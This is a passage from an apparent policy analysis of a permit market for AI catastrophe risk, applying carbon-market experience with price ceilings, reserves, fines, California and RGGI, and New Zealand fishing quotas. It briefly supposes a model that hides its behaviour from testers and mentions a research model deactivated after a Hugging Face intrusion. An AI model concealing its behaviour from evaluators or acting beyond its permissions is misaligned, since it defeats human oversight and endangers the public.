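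The true excess may be larger. If each permit represents two millionths of true risk, as the regulator assumed when it set the cap, total risk including sources outside the market is 50 + 2 × 137.5 = 325 millionths, compared with the 250 the legislature tolerated.

A price ceiling can also start a rush for permits. Murray and colleagues warn that companies which expect a tighter cap and a higher price ceiling will buy cheap extra permits now and save them. Traders in the sulphur dioxide market did look ahead, since the price began to climb in 2004, when the government was debating a cut that would start in 2010. An American climate bill of the time, S. 1766, was meant to prevent a rush by limiting sales of extra permits to one month of the year and forbidding companies to save them. But a company could still surrender the extra permits and save its ordinary ones. Likewise, the four developers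 could cover all 137.5 millionths with extra permits and save the year's 100 ordinary permits.

In an AI market, the discovery of a new danger would make everyone expect a tighter cap. Developers would then buy the most extra permits just when the regulator most wanted to reduce the risk. A limited reserve at least puts a maximum on how many they can buy.

### Fines and reserves that do the same thing

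A regulator can create a price ceiling without meaning to. Suppose the law sets no ceiling but fines a developer $50 million for each missing permit, and a developer who pays the fine no longer owes the permit. When costs double, the developers surrender 100 permits and pay fines on another 37.5. They make the same cuts as under the price ceiling and pay the same $1.875 billion. This breach is even easier to miss, because the number of permits surrendered equals the cap.

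Jacoby and Ellerman (2002), in *The Safety Valve and Climate Policy*, describe such fines as formally analogous to a safety valve and compare them to parking fines, which nearly every offender pays. The effect of a fine depends on how it compares with the cost of complying. Denmark capped its power stations' carbon dioxide at about 30 percent below their recent average, but charged only about $5 for each ton above the cap. Jacoby and Ellerman call this arrangement "a tax with tradable exemptions". The American fine for sulphur dioxide was so far above the cost of cutting emissions that power plants had almost no reason to pay it.

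An AI regulator would find it hard to set a safely high fine because nobody knows what cutting risk will cost. A fine of $80 million is twice the expected permit price in the example. If costs tripled, the permit price would have to reach $120 million to hold the cap, so developers would pay the fine instead and impose 133 millionths of catastrophe probability. The European Commission proposed a better rule in 2001, a fine equal to a fixed sum or twice the recent average permit price, whichever was higher. Because such a fine rises with the permit price, paying it is rarely cheaper than buying permits.

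Europe's carbon market also requires a plant that has paid its fine to make up the missing permits. Suppose C is one permit short when the price is $80 million, the fine is $50 million and money earns 10 percent interest. If C expects the same permit price next year, the permit it will owe then costs $72.7 million in today's money. Running short would therefore cost C $122.7 million, so it buys the permit now. Even with an $8 million fine, buying now would be cheaper. But if C expects the price to fall to $20 million, the fine and the later permit together cost $68.2 million, and C will choose to run short. In effect, C borrows a permit from next year and pays the fine as interest, and this year's risk still exceeds the cap.

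The regulator can also breach the cap through a reserve, if it creates the reserve permits in addition to the 100 it issues. A reserve of 40 permits at $50 million would produce the same result as the price ceiling, because developers would buy 37.5 of them. If the reserve held only 20, developers would buy them all, and the risk would be 120 millionths. To be accurate, the law would then have to give the cap as "100 to 120 permits".

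The Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change* (2004) observes that a safety valve moves much of the political argument from the emissions target to the level of the fee, which here is the price ceiling. If the legislature set the cap but an agency could change the ceiling, developers would lobby the agency to lower it. Lowering the ceiling from $50 million to $40 million while costs were double would add 12.5 millionths of risk without changing the cap.

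### What a price ceiling implies about the cost of catastrophe

*A Safety Valve for Emissions Trading* (Stranlund 2009) shows that when each unit of pollution does the same expected harm, the best price ceiling equals that harm. If a regulator sells permits that each cover a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a price ceiling of $50 million is therefore right only if the catastrophe would cost $50 million ÷ 10^-6, or $50 trillion. If each permit really covers a two-in-a-million chance, the same price implies a loss of only $25 trillion.

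Fifty trillion dollars is less than half of what the world produces in a year. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is about $6,000 for each person alive. American safety regulators typically value each death they prevent at more than $10 million. At $10 million a life, extinction would cost $83,000 trillion and a permit would have to cost $83 billion. The $10 million figure reflects American incomes and is probably too high for the world as a whole, but even a hundredth of it would make the permit price $830 million.

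With the example's invented costs, a price ceiling that high would never take effect. Even after costs double, the last cut in risk by C or D would cost $400 million, so at any higher price all four developers would reduce their risk to zero. A price ceiling can loosen the cap in this market only if it implies a cost of extinction below $400 trillion, or about $48,000 a person.

Legislators may set the price ceiling without doing this arithmetic. Murray and colleagues say the ceiling should in principle reflect the benefit of cutting emissions, but they expect policymakers to look for one that is simply "not too high" for the economy. In an AI market, a ceiling chosen this way would put a low value on human survival, even though no one had argued for that value.

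### The case for limiting the price

A firm cap also implies a value for the catastrophe, but that value changes with the cost of cuts. At the expected costs, the hundredth cut costs $40 million, so a legislature weighing costs against benefits would choose a cap of 100 only if it valued the catastrophe at $40 trillion. If costs double, the same cap implies a value of $80 trillion. It seems odd to pay twice as much to avoid the same chance of the same catastrophe.

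Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, worked out when a regulator that is unsure of costs should fix the price and when it should fix the quantity. The expected advantage of fixing the price is approximately

Δ = σ² (B″ + C″) / (2C″²).

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, or how much more expensive each successive cut is than the last. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is zero if every cut is equally valuable and negative if later cuts are worth less. A price is better when Δ is positive, meaning marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit.

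In a market for probability, expected damage is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by the damage it would cause. Each one-in-a-million reduction in that chance is worth the same as the one before, so B″ is zero and Δ is σ²/(2C″). This is always positive, so the formula favours a price however uncertain the costs of reducing risk are.

For the four developers together, marginal cost rises by $0.4 million with each millionth cut, so C″ is 0.4. Suppose marginal cost is equally likely to be $10 million higher or lower than expected, so σ² is 100, and suppose the catastrophe would cost $40 trillion. Fixing the price at $40 million per millionth is then worth 100/0.8, or $125 million, a year more than fixing the cap at 100 millionths. Under the fixed price, the developers impose 125 millionths when cuts are expensive and 75 when they are cheap. The average is still 100, so a legislature that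 cares only about the risk over 50 years loses almost nothing.

A price ceiling without a floor lets average risk rise above the cap. With a ceiling of $40 million and a cap of 100, the risk is 125 when cuts are expensive and 100 when they are cheap, or 112.5 on average. Jacoby and Ellerman noted in 2002 that safety valve proposals had left out the floor, although the same logic supports one. Stranlund finds that a regulator with a price ceiling should issue fewer permits than it would without one.

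*Combining price and quantity controls to mitigate global climate change* (Pizer, 2002) used simulations to estimate that the best price policy would bring five times the net benefit of the best quantity policy. An earlier version, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* (Pizer, 1997), put the gains at $337 billion and $69 billion respectively. Adding permits to the best tax improved it only slightly, but adding a price ceiling to an overly strict cap avoided much of the loss from its strictness. A ceiling is therefore useful if legislators are likely to set the cap too strictly.

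Those simulations assumed that damage rises smoothly as the planet warms. Critics objected that the climate might have a threshold beyond which damage rises sharply, and that a firm cap would be safer. Pizer (2003), in *Climate Change Catastrophes*, tested this with a much steeper damage curve, in which six degrees of warming could cost 45 percent of world output instead of about 5 percent. A firm cap could then do better than a price, but never by more than 10 percent. One reason is that nobody knows exactly how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, so capping emissions doesn't guarantee staying below the threshold.

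A cap on official estimates doesn't guarantee a limit on true risk. Crossing a threshold may suddenly turn a small harm into an enormous one, but a permit denominated in probability already accounts for this because it measures the chance of crossing the threshold.

### Reasons to keep the cap firm

Weitzman's formula would favour a cap in this market only if marginal benefit were steeper than marginal cost. If removing a millionth of risk is worth $40 million when the total risk is 100 millionths, it would have to be worth more than $80 million when the total is 200 millionths.

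A legislature might accept something like that if it regards the cap as a right, so that nobody may expose the public to a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000, and a developer's payment to the treasury does not make up for doing so. Most of the people at risk live in other countries, and they receive none of the money. The benefit of reducing risk then changes abruptly at the cap, and Weitzman strongly favours setting quantities over prices in such cases. One of his examples is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, but offering a price might bring too few planes. A legal right needs a limit somewhere, although a critic could object that 1 in 10,000 is just a round number and that a risk of 1.01 in 10,000 is hardly worse. The right offers little protection if anyone can exceed the limit for a fee.

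Aversion to ruin is a weaker argument for a cap than it seems. Someone who finds extinction uniquely terrible should value preventing it more, which raises the right price but leaves B″ at zero. To make B″ negative, they would have to think that raising the probability of extinction from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 is worse than raising it from 0 to 1 in 10,000. That is inconsistent with expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, although plenty of people may feel that way.

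Uncertainty about the cost of a catastrophe is a stronger argument against a low price ceiling. Suppose the regulator sees a 90 percent chance that the catastrophe would cost $50 trillion and a 10 percent chance that it would cost $5,000 trillion. The expected cost is $545 trillion, so the right price is $545 million per permit, high enough to make every developer in the example cut its risk to zero. If the regulator used the most likely cost instead, it would set the price at $50 million and sell 37.5 extra permits when costs doubled.

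Even if the regulator estimates the average damage correctly, a price can fail when whatever makes systems dangerous also makes their risk expensive to reduce. For example, a new kind of model might hide its behaviour from testers, which would make it harder to fix and lead evaluators to underestimate its risk. Weitzman shows that uncertainty about benefits normally affects price and quantity controls equally, but that the case for a fixed quantity is stronger when costs and benefits rise together.

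In the example, a modest link between the cost of cuts and the true risk per permit is enough to cancel the price's advantage over the cap. Suppose each permit covers an eighth more true risk than average when cuts are expensive, and an eighth less when they are cheap. In the expensive case, removing one permit's worth of risk is then worth $45 million, and the best number of cuts is 87.5. A price of $40 million leads to 75 cuts and the cap leads to 100, so each misses the best number by 12.5. The two also miss by equal amounts in the cheap case. If the link is any stronger, the cap is better.

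Extra permits can also make other developers' systems more dangerous, for instance when a release leads rivals to shorten their testing. Each added millionth may then do more harm than the one before, which would make B″ negative.

The formula supports a price set at the full expected damage, but that price would probably be too high to loosen the cap. The formula doesn't justify a low price ceiling, which is a concession to developers' costs. It seems better to keep the cap and look for other ways to help developers when costs jump.

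### Relief without extra risk

The regulator could fill the reserve from within the cap by issuing 80 permits and holding back 20. At the expected costs, the 80 permits would sell for $48 million each, so the reserve would stay unsold and the yearly risk would be 80 millionths. If costs doubled, the price would rise toward $96 million, and selling the reserve would bring it down to $80 million, the same price as under the cap alone. This always keeps the yearly risk at or below 100 millionths, but developers pay more in ordinary years without getting any extra relief when costs are high.

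Murray and colleagues also describe a reserve taken from future years, which would allow 120 permits this year and 80 the next. This reserve preserves the total over several years but breaks a yearly limit, much as borrowing does. If costs were still double in the second year, the price would reach $96 million, and developers would press the government to refill the reserve.

The regulator could instead spend the proceeds of extra permits on reducing risk outside the market. Murray and colleagues mention a similar use of reserve revenue, buying emission cuts from sources that the cap doesn't cover. In the example, however, even eliminating all the sources outside the market would not make up for the extra permits, because the 37.5 extra permits represent 75 millionths of true risk and those sources impose only 50.

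The regulator can help developers financially without adding risk. If costs doubled and the regulator kept the cap, it could auction the 100 permits for $8 billion and return $4 billion to the developers in equal shares. Each would get $1 billion regardless of its official estimate, so cutting one permit's worth of risk would still save it $80 million. The public might reasonably object to compensating AI companies for unexpectedly high costs.

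A more drastic option is to halt new activity when the price reaches its limit. Suppose after costs double, developers want 137.5 permits at $50 million each, 40 of them for models they plan to start training or release later in the year. If the regulator suspends those plans but lets models already in use keep running, demand at that price falls to 97.5 permits, and the price drops back below $50 million even though no extra permits are issued.

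A halt limits the price of permits, but the shortage still costs developers whatever the suspended models would have earned. A halt can also hold back a valuable new model while an old one of little use keeps running. The regulator could reduce that waste by letting a developer launch a new model if the developer retires others with at least as much estimated risk.

Developers would also have reasons to manipulate a halt. Some would rush to start training before the price reached the limit, and an established company might bid up the price to block a newcomer. The regulator should therefore base the halt on the average price over several weeks, and count a training run as new unless the developer already holds the permits to finish it.

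## How price limits have worked in California and RGGI

California and RGGI, the carbon market for power stations in eleven eastern states, have combined a cap with price limits for more than a decade. California has a price floor, a two-tier reserve and a price ceiling, but its prices have stayed too low to test the upper limits. RGGI has a floor and a reserve. It has sold reserve permits in at least seven auctions and emptied the reserve in each of the past three years.

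### California's four prices

The California Air Resources Board (CARB), which runs the state's market, sells no permits at auction below a minimum price. Each year it also moves some permits from the cap into a reserve and offers them at two higher fixed prices. The 2026 prices in the table come from CARB's *Cost Containment Information*, and the quantities come from CARB's *2026 Annual Allowance Price Containment Reserve Notice* (2025).

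| Limit | Price per ton in 2026 | Permits available | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction floor | $27.94 | The ordinary supply | Yes |
| First reserve tier | $65.31 | 66,811,000 | Yes |
| Second reserve tier | $83.92 | 89,537,000 | Yes |
| Price ceiling | $102.52 | As many as companies need | Not the newly issued ones |

All four prices rise each year by 5 percent plus inflation. CARB offers a reserve sale every September, shortly before companies must surrender permits, and after any auction that clears at or above 60 percent of the first tier's price. That threshold is $39.19 in 2026. CARB holds the sale only if at least one company commits to taking part. The February and May 2026 auctions cleared at $27.94 and $28.81, so companies had no reason to pay the first tier's price of $65.31. In September CARB (2026) offered as many reserve permits as it had listed the previous December.

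If companies emptied the reserve, CARB could hold a sale at the price ceiling. Only companies short of permits for that November's deadline could buy, and only as many as they needed. CARB could sell them some leftover reserve permits, which the California Code of Regulations' *Sale of Allowances from the Allowance Price Containment Reserve* sets aside for these sales. It would also issue new permits, called price ceiling units, as needed. These units would let companies' total emissions exceed the cap, so CARB must spend the proceeds on cutting emissions by at least one ton per unit. CARB (2025) explains that these cuts must be permanent, verifiable, and beyond what the law requires or what would have happened anyway.

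The regulation also stops companies from surrendering the extra permits and saving their ordinary ones, which the American climate bill S. 1766 would have allowed. According to the text reproduced by Justia, a legal website, the state uses up a company's other permits before it counts any price ceiling units.

In September 2025 the legislature extended the programme to 2045. ICAP reports that the new law requires CARB to keep strong limits on the price. CARB must also remove one permit from a future year's supply for every offset credit (earned by cutting emissions outside the market) that a company uses. In May 2026 CARB finished new rules, which include about $800 million of extra support for industry through 2030, according to ICAP. The rules did not change the prices or quantities in that September's reserve sale. In the first auction after CARB adopted them, permits for a future year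 rose from $28.76 to $32.75, according to Environmental Defense Fund's *California’s latest cap-and-invest auction reflects growing market confidence and progress towards linkage* (2026), but this was still only about half the first reserve price.

### Why the price tends to sit at a limit

In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Borenstein, Bushnell, Wolak and Zaragoza-Watkins (2019) worked out what price traders should have expected before California's market opened in 2013. They fitted a statistical model to past data on the state's economy, fuel prices, driving, electricity and industry, and used it to simulate many possible paths for emissions up to 2020. They then allowed for a range of emissions cuts from other policies, such as renewable energy quotas, and estimated how much further companies would cut in response to a permit price. They compared total emissions over the eight years with the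 total supply of permits, because companies could save permits for later years.

Simulated emissions varied by far more than any price between the floor and the top of the reserve could change them. In most simulations, companies either had permits to spare even at the floor or ran short even at the highest price. Borenstein and his co-authors therefore expected the price to end up near one of these limits, more likely the floor. The other policies made a price between the limits even less likely, because they forced companies to make many cuts regardless of the permit price, which left fewer cuts for the price to bring about.

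The same thing would happen in the four-developer market. With a price floor of $24 million and a ceiling of $50 million, the developers cut 60 permits' worth of risk at the floor and 125 at the ceiling. Since the cap is 100, the price falls between the limits only if their uncontrolled risk is between 160 and 225. If the regulator thinks any figure from 50 to 500 is equally likely, there is about a 14 percent chance that the price falls between the limits, a 24 percent chance that it is at the floor and a 61 percent chance that it is at the ceiling. If the uncontrolled risk were 500, the regulator would have to sell 275 extra permits.

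Estimates of catastrophe risk can easily differ by a factor of ten, so a range this wide is realistic. A legislature should spend more time on the price limits than on the cap.

California's auction prices mostly stayed close to the floor until 2020, as Borenstein and his co-authors expected. In 2023 and 2024 they rose well above it without reaching the reserve. These prices can still fit that expectation, because traders who don't know which limit will apply in the end will pay something in between. If they saw a 90 percent chance that permits would be worth $27.94 and a 10 percent chance of $65.31, they would pay about $31.70, ignoring interest.

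### How often RGGI has used its reserve

RGGI created its cost containment reserve in 2014. If bidders at an auction want more permits at a set trigger price than the states have offered, the states add permits from the reserve until they have met the demand or the reserve runs out. If it runs out, the auction price can end up well above the trigger. The states refill the reserve every January.

Potomac Economics monitors the RGGI market for the states. Its *Annual Report on the Market for RGGI CO2 Allowances* (2025) is the main source for the trigger prices and quantities below, and its *Market Monitor Report for Auction 71* (2026) is the source for the 2026 figures.

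| Auction | Trigger price | Reserve permits sold (millions) | Share of that year's cap | Auction price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | $4.00 | 5.0 | 5% | $4.00 |
| September 2015 | $6.00 | 10.0 | 11% | $6.02 |
| December 2021 | $13.00 | 3.9 | 3% | $13.00 |
| December 2023 | $14.88 | 5.6 | 5% | $14.88 |
| March 2024 | $15.92 | 8.4 | 10% | $16.00 |
| March 2025 | $17.03 | 8.1 | 10% | $19.76 |
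| March 2026 | $18.22 | 7.8 | 10% | $24.99 |

Virginia rejoined the market in July 2026 with another 1.148 million reserve permits for the rest of the year. *Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative's September auction raises over $1 billion* (Courtin, Goodman and Brindle, 2026) reports a price of $37.65, about twice the trigger, so under the rules the states should have sold Virginia's reserve permits at that auction too.

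The reserve held the price at the trigger only while it had enough permits to meet demand. Potomac Economics found that prices rose steeply after the March 2024 auction emptied that year's reserve, and the auction price reached $25.75 by September. In March 2026 the reserve increased the number of permits on sale by 43 percent, from about 18.2 million to 26 million, but the price still finished almost $7 above the trigger.

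Permit prices can be high even when companies have more permits than they need. Companies started 2021 with a surplus of 95.5 million permits, so when they bought reserve permits from the states that December, they were presumably buying for later years. The Acadia Center's *RGGI auction sets new highs, demonstrates need for climate and justice reforms* criticized the sale because it added permits to an oversupplied market and would allow more pollution.

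### Additions to a cap that stayed the same on paper

Every reserve permit in the table was additional to the cap, and both RGGI's market monitor and the EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, use that phrase. The states published each sale but did not restate the cap afterwards. The official cap for 2025 was 81.3 million tons, or 66.6 million after a deduction for old surplus permits. The 8.1 million reserve permits raise the second figure by 12 percent, to 74.7 million.

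From 2024 to 2026 the reserve sold out each March, in the first auction of the year. Companies could predict this in 2025 and 2026, because the market price in the previous December was already above the new year's trigger. When the reserve sells out every year, its allowances are effectively part of the cap.

The states eventually took back the 15 million reserve permits they had sold in 2014 and 2015. Those sales had added about 3 percent to the 467 million permits distributed between 2014 and 2020, and many of the permits ended up in the surplus that remained at the end of 2020. The states then deducted that surplus from the permits they sold between 2021 and 2025. They have decided to make no more deductions of this kind, so they have no plan to take back the roughly 34 million reserve permits sold since 2021.

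High prices have also created pressure to change other parts of the market's design. In May 2026 RGGI (2026) announced that sustained high auction prices would not meet the states' goals and might require them to consider changes. Caiazza, in *RGGI Is Running Out of Gas*, a blog post critical of the programme, reports that the states then added about 3.5 million permits from accounts set aside for other purposes to the September auction, with another 2.2 million to follow in December. An AI regulator would probably face the same demand for more permits once its reserve was empty, even if the law described the cap as firm.

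### The larger reserve from 2027

The RGGI states finished their third programme review in July 2025, and the changes start on 1 January 2027. RGGI's published figures cover the ten states that took part, which exclude Virginia. The cap will be 69.8 million tons in 2027, instead of the planned 75.7 million, and will fall to 9.0 million by 2037. Two reserves of about 11.75 million permits each will have trigger prices of $19.50 and $29.25 in 2027, both rising 7 percent a year. An auction floor of $9.00 will replace a mechanism that withholds permits when prices are low, which the states have never needed to use. DEC and NYSERDA, which run the programme in New York, have announced that the state has adopted the changes.

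The September 2026 price of $37.65 was above both new triggers. If prices stay there, the states will sell all 23.5 million reserve permits in 2027 and bring that year's supply to 93.3 million. That would exceed both the 2025 cap and the roughly 86 million tons that power stations in the ten states emitted in 2025. In 2037 the two reserves together would be 2.6 times the cap.

RGGI publishes how reserve sales would affect its cap. Without them, the cap in 2037 will be 89 percent lower than in 2025. The reduction will be 74 percent if the states sell the first reserve every year, and 60 percent if they sell both. An AI regulator should also show its ceiling with and without reserve sales. Its headline figure should include the reserve, because the record since 2024 suggests that the reserve will sell.

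### What an AI regulator could copy

California provides little evidence about how a price ceiling works when it is needed, because no company there has had to buy at the ceiling price. The state's price floor has been used more, including in February 2026, when it set the price.

A floor would also partly protect against official estimates that are too low. In the earlier example where every official estimate was half the true risk, permits cost nothing and the true risk stayed at 200 millionths. If the regulator won't sell permits below $24 million each, removing one true millionth saves a developer half a permit, or $12 million. A and B then cut 12 millionths each and C and D cut 3 each, so the true risk falls to 170. That is still far too high, but the regulator gets the reduction without having to discover its mistake.

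California's rules for ceiling sales would work well in an AI permit market. The regulator could sell extra permits only to developers that have used up their ordinary permits and still need more. Giving the extra permits a separate name would let anyone count them, so a breach of the cap would be less likely to go unnoticed.

An AI regulator would need to fill its reserve differently from California. California's 156 million reserve permits came from within the cap, but they built up over many years, and companies could in principle buy them all in one year. If an AI regulator held back 20 permits a year and sold none for five years, it would have 100 in reserve, enough to double the permitted risk in the sixth year. The regulator should therefore cancel unsold reserve permits at the end of each year.

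The hardest part to copy is California's promise to make up for the extra emissions that a ceiling sale allows. By the time of such a sale, companies in the market would have made nearly every cut that costs less than $102.52 a ton, so CARB would have to find cheaper cuts elsewhere, perhaps in forestry or farming. Even for carbon, there may not be enough good projects. RGGI allowed credits for outside projects for years, but only one project ever earned any, for a total of 53,506 tons. RGGI will accept no new projects from 2027.

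A regulator selling extra risk permits at $50 million each would face a worse version of the same problem. The four developers would already have made every cut that costs less than that, so the regulator would have to spend the money on reducing risk from outside the market. It might pay for better screening of DNA orders, or pay small companies to withdraw dangerous models. Some of these cuts could be cheap, since nobody has had to look for them before. But nobody can directly measure a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, so the regulator would be relying on another set of estimates, made by people who want the grant.

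There may also be too little outside risk to remove. In the four-developer example, eliminating all of it would offset only 25 of the 37.5 extra permits that developers want when costs double. DNA screening would also make the developers' own models safer, but that should already lower their official estimates, so this reduction could not count again as a replacement.

Replacement cuts might also arrive a year late. That delay hardly matters for carbon dioxide, but in a market for risk permits, the extra permits would already have pushed risk above any annual limit.

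An AI regulator should therefore reverse California's sequence. It could first spend auction revenue on reducing outside risk, have a second team of assessors check the result, and then sell only as many extra permits as the verified reduction covers. With a verified reduction of 10 millionths, it could sell 5 extra permits, because it assumes each permit represents two millionths of true risk. If there were no verified reduction, it would sell no extra permits and the price would rise above $50 million.

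## When a model's estimated risk is revised upward

Evaluators may find that an official risk estimate was too low after a developer has bought permits based on it. Suppose C holds 40 permits for a model that runs all year. At the end of June, evaluators discover a flaw that raises their estimate of the model's yearly risk from 40 millionths to 100. The model therefore imposed an estimated 50 millionths in the first half of the year, although C owed only 20 permits for that period under the old estimate. If C changes nothing, the model will impose another 50 millionths in the second half, but C has only 20 permits left.

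C can still reduce the second 50 by repairing the model or switching it off, but nothing can undo the first 50, because people have already been exposed to that risk. The regulator could demand a true-up, a later adjustment of the permits owed, and make C surrender 30 more for the first half. That would leave 30 fewer permits for the rest of the year, so later risk would fall to offset the earlier excess, but the people exposed in the first half would not benefit.

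A charge for past risk is useful mainly because a developer that expects one will take more care over its first estimate. The charge would be better collected in money than in permits, especially when a flaw affects every system. If a discovery at the end of June doubled all four developers' estimates, their combined 50 remaining permits would last three months at the new rate. If they also had to make up the shortfall for the first half of the year, they would owe all 50 at once and every model would have to stop on 1 July. The risk of running the models from July onwards is the same in both cases.

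### When to expect bad news

A regulator that charges permits for its average estimate of a model's risk should not expect that estimate to rise on average. If it expects new evidence to raise the estimate on average, it should raise the estimate now. Suppose a model has a 99 percent chance of carrying 10 millionths of risk and a 1 percent chance of carrying 3,010 millionths. The average is 9.9 + 30.1 = 40 millionths. A test that reveals which figure is correct will lower the estimate by 30 millionths in 99 cases out of 100 and raise it by 2,970 millionths in the other, so the expected change is zero.

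Most revisions of such an estimate are downward. With 50 independent models of this kind, there is about a 60 percent chance that all of them turn out to be safer than estimated. A regulator with that record might wrongly conclude that it had been too strict.

Raw risk scores tend to rise later because developers release the models that score lowest. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model whose true risks average 40 millionths, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and the test adds random error of the same size. The lowest-scoring version will score about 18 on average, but its true risk will average about 29. A regulator that requires 18 permits should therefore expect to require 11 more later. It can avoid this by moving each score halfway back towards the average of 40, since half the variation between scores is error, but to do that it has to know about the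 nine versions the developer discarded. Alternatively, it could test the chosen version again and ignore the first score.

Developers' private knowledge also biases estimates downward. Suppose the regulator rates ten models at 40 each, while their developers know that five carry 20 and five carry 60. Developers with the safer models present their evidence, and the others stay quiet. The official total falls from 400 to 300, although the true total is still 400, and each of the five remaining estimates is 20 too low. The regulator could raise its estimate for any model whose developer could have presented evidence and didn't, but this would also penalise developers that hadn't run the relevant test.

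Trout sees the same conflict of interest in his indemnity scheme, where developers help to estimate the risks they pay for. He suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee and surveying mostly independent experts. Respondents would also earn more for answers that proved more common than other respondents had predicted, a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum that is meant to reward honesty.

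### Four ways to charge for a higher estimate

The table compares four rules in a milder case. The regulator raises C's estimate from 40 to 60 just after C has bought its permits for the year, and the other estimates stay the same.

| Rule | Official total (millionths) | Who bears the loss | Effect on the search for bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze C's estimate until its next purchase | 120 | The public | C loses nothing this year by looking |
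| Demand extra permits from C | 100 | C | C would rather not look, but its rivals would |
| Scale down everyone's permits | 100 | All four developers | No developer wants anyone to look |
| Draw on a common buffer of 20 permits | 100 | Everyone who paid into the buffer | C loses little by looking, and little by being dangerous |

Freezing the estimate makes costs predictable. Trout's scheme comes close to a freeze, since it would survey experts at regular intervals, perhaps yearly, and fix the fee scale between surveys. Banerjee and Raju argue instead for estimating risk continually, because updates, new data and new users keep changing a system after its release. Their method would compare a system's behaviour with a statistical model's predictions and adjust the risk estimate when the two differed. A bill that changed every day would be hard to plan for, so a regulator might defer small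 changes until the next quarter and apply large ones at once. A full freeze would also give C a reason to delay a worrying test until just after it had bought its permits.

If C has to find extra permits, the price of a permit rises from $40 million to $48 million. C buys 18 more permits and cuts its risk by another two permits' worth, at a total cost of about $950 million. A, B and D make a small profit by selling to C, so they have a reason to look for flaws in its model.

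Under the scaling rule, each permit covers five sixths of the activity it used to cover. A and B fall to 8.3 millionths each, C falls from 60 to 50, and D falls to 33.3. D gives up as many permits' worth of activity as C, although nobody has found anything wrong with D's system.

A buffer of permits, set aside from within the cap like a reserve, spreads the loss among developers in advance. C's revision uses all 20 permits in the buffer. Developers pay for this protection every year through a permit price of $48 million, whether or not anyone's estimate rises.

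Whichever rule applies, it should count downward revisions of the risk estimate as well as upward ones. For the earlier model, a test gives C a 99 percent chance of saving 30 permits, worth $1.2 billion, and a 1 percent chance of having to withdraw the model. If the model earns $3 billion a year after permit costs, the test has an expected value to C of more than $1.1 billion. If estimates could only go up, C would expect to lose money by running the test.

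C could still save $3 billion by hiding a bad result from a private test. If the regulator had a one-in-four chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed $12 billion to deter C. The regulator should therefore charge nothing for past risk when a developer promptly reports a bad result, and impose a heavy fine when it hides one.

### When no number of permits is enough

If the test confirms the bad case, C needs 3,010 permits a year, thirty times as many as exist. The model would add more than 8 millionths to the probability of catastrophe each day, so C's own 40 permits would last less than five days and all 100 would last 12. Requiring C to buy permits or pay a fine would therefore make no sense. The law should require C to switch the model off as soon as C lacks the permits to cover the new estimate, and to keep it off until evaluators have checked a repair.

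The regulator should also act before a warning is confirmed. The average estimate reaches the ceiling of 100 once the chance of the bad case rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. If an early warning put that chance at 10 percent, the average would be 310, and the model would have to stop even though it was 90 percent likely to be safe. Nine out of ten such orders would prove unnecessary, and developers would resent them. When a developer reports a warning itself and the model proves safe, the regulator could use auction revenue to repay part of the developer's lost income.

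OpenAI's staff had to judge a warning like this in June 2026, before the Hugging Face intrusion, and let the evaluation continue. OpenAI later deactivated the research model, which ended its risk but could not reverse the intrusion. It could not have withdrawn the model completely if it had published the weights. In the hard case, a two-week delay between a warning and a shutdown would add 115 millionths of risk, more than the annual ceiling.

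Buying extra permits also fails when one discovery raises many estimates at once, as finding a flaw in a common training method might. If all four estimates double, every developer wants to buy permits and none has any to spare. Demand can then fall only if developers switch systems off or make them safer. Scaling down everyone's permits is reasonable when the flaw is shared, since each developer's loss reflects its own part in the problem, but C should cover the increase if only its own model is flawed.

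### New Zealand's fishing quotas

In October 1986 New Zealand introduced transferable quotas for most of its fisheries, each entitling its owner to catch a set number of tons a year forever. It had to replace them when the outlook for the fisheries worsened. Mace and Sissenwine (1992), who worked there, describe the early years in *ITQs in New Zealand*. The government based inshore quotas on past catches, which fishermen had probably inflated in anticipation. It then spent NZ$42.4 million buying back 15,700 tons of quota, much of which fishermen might never have used, and cut another 9,500 tons without buying it.

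After that, the government intended to buy quota at the market price whenever scientists lowered a catch limit, and to sell more whenever they raised one. Officials thought the limits were conservative, so they expected to sell. An early plan included a fund to save the proceeds for later purchases, but nobody set it up. In three years the government took in NZ$84.2 million from selling and leasing quota, used the industry's payments for other public purposes, and bought back no more quota.

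The scientists' revisions were mostly downward. In 1989 they estimated a sustainable yearly catch for 110 fish stocks. The estimate was more than 10 percent below the legal limit for 82 stocks and more than 10 percent above it for only seven. Part of the gap may reflect a cautious measure, the catch that a stock could sustain every year. But a second measure, which allowed for changes in the size of the stock, was also below the limit for seven of the nine stocks where scientists could use it. Many of the original limits had been set at recent catches, which were often the highest on record, so the government had started from overly favorable figures, as a developer does when it picks its best test score.

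The worst case was orange roughy, a deep-water fish that proved far less productive than people had thought. The catch limit for the largest stock was three times the most optimistic estimate of what it could sustain. On one fishing ground, the Chatham Rise, buying back enough quota could have cost more than NZ$100 million. Parliament instead changed the law so that, from April 1990, each quota was a share of whatever limit the government set that year, and owners bore the cost of a cut in proportion to their holdings.

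To win the industry's agreement, the government froze quota royalties for five years and promised to use them to compensate the industry for cuts. But the fish that needed the largest cuts also brought in most of the royalties, so cutting their limits reduced the money available for compensation. The industry brought a NZ$150 million lawsuit, which the two sides settled out of court. The government lowered some catch limits, including one for orange roughy from 12,000 tons to 1,900. It lowered the Chatham Rise limit from 32,800 tons to 23,800, then postponed further cuts that the industry opposed. By then, scientists estimated the sustainable catch there at 7,000 to 9,000 tons and thought a collapse had become more likely.

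If permits were defined as shares of the ceiling, an AI regulator would not have to pay to buy them back, but it would still face the pressure that delayed the cuts on the Chatham Rise. The law should therefore shrink each permit by a formula as soon as a shared flaw raises the official risk total, without waiting for a minister to decide.

### California's forest buffer

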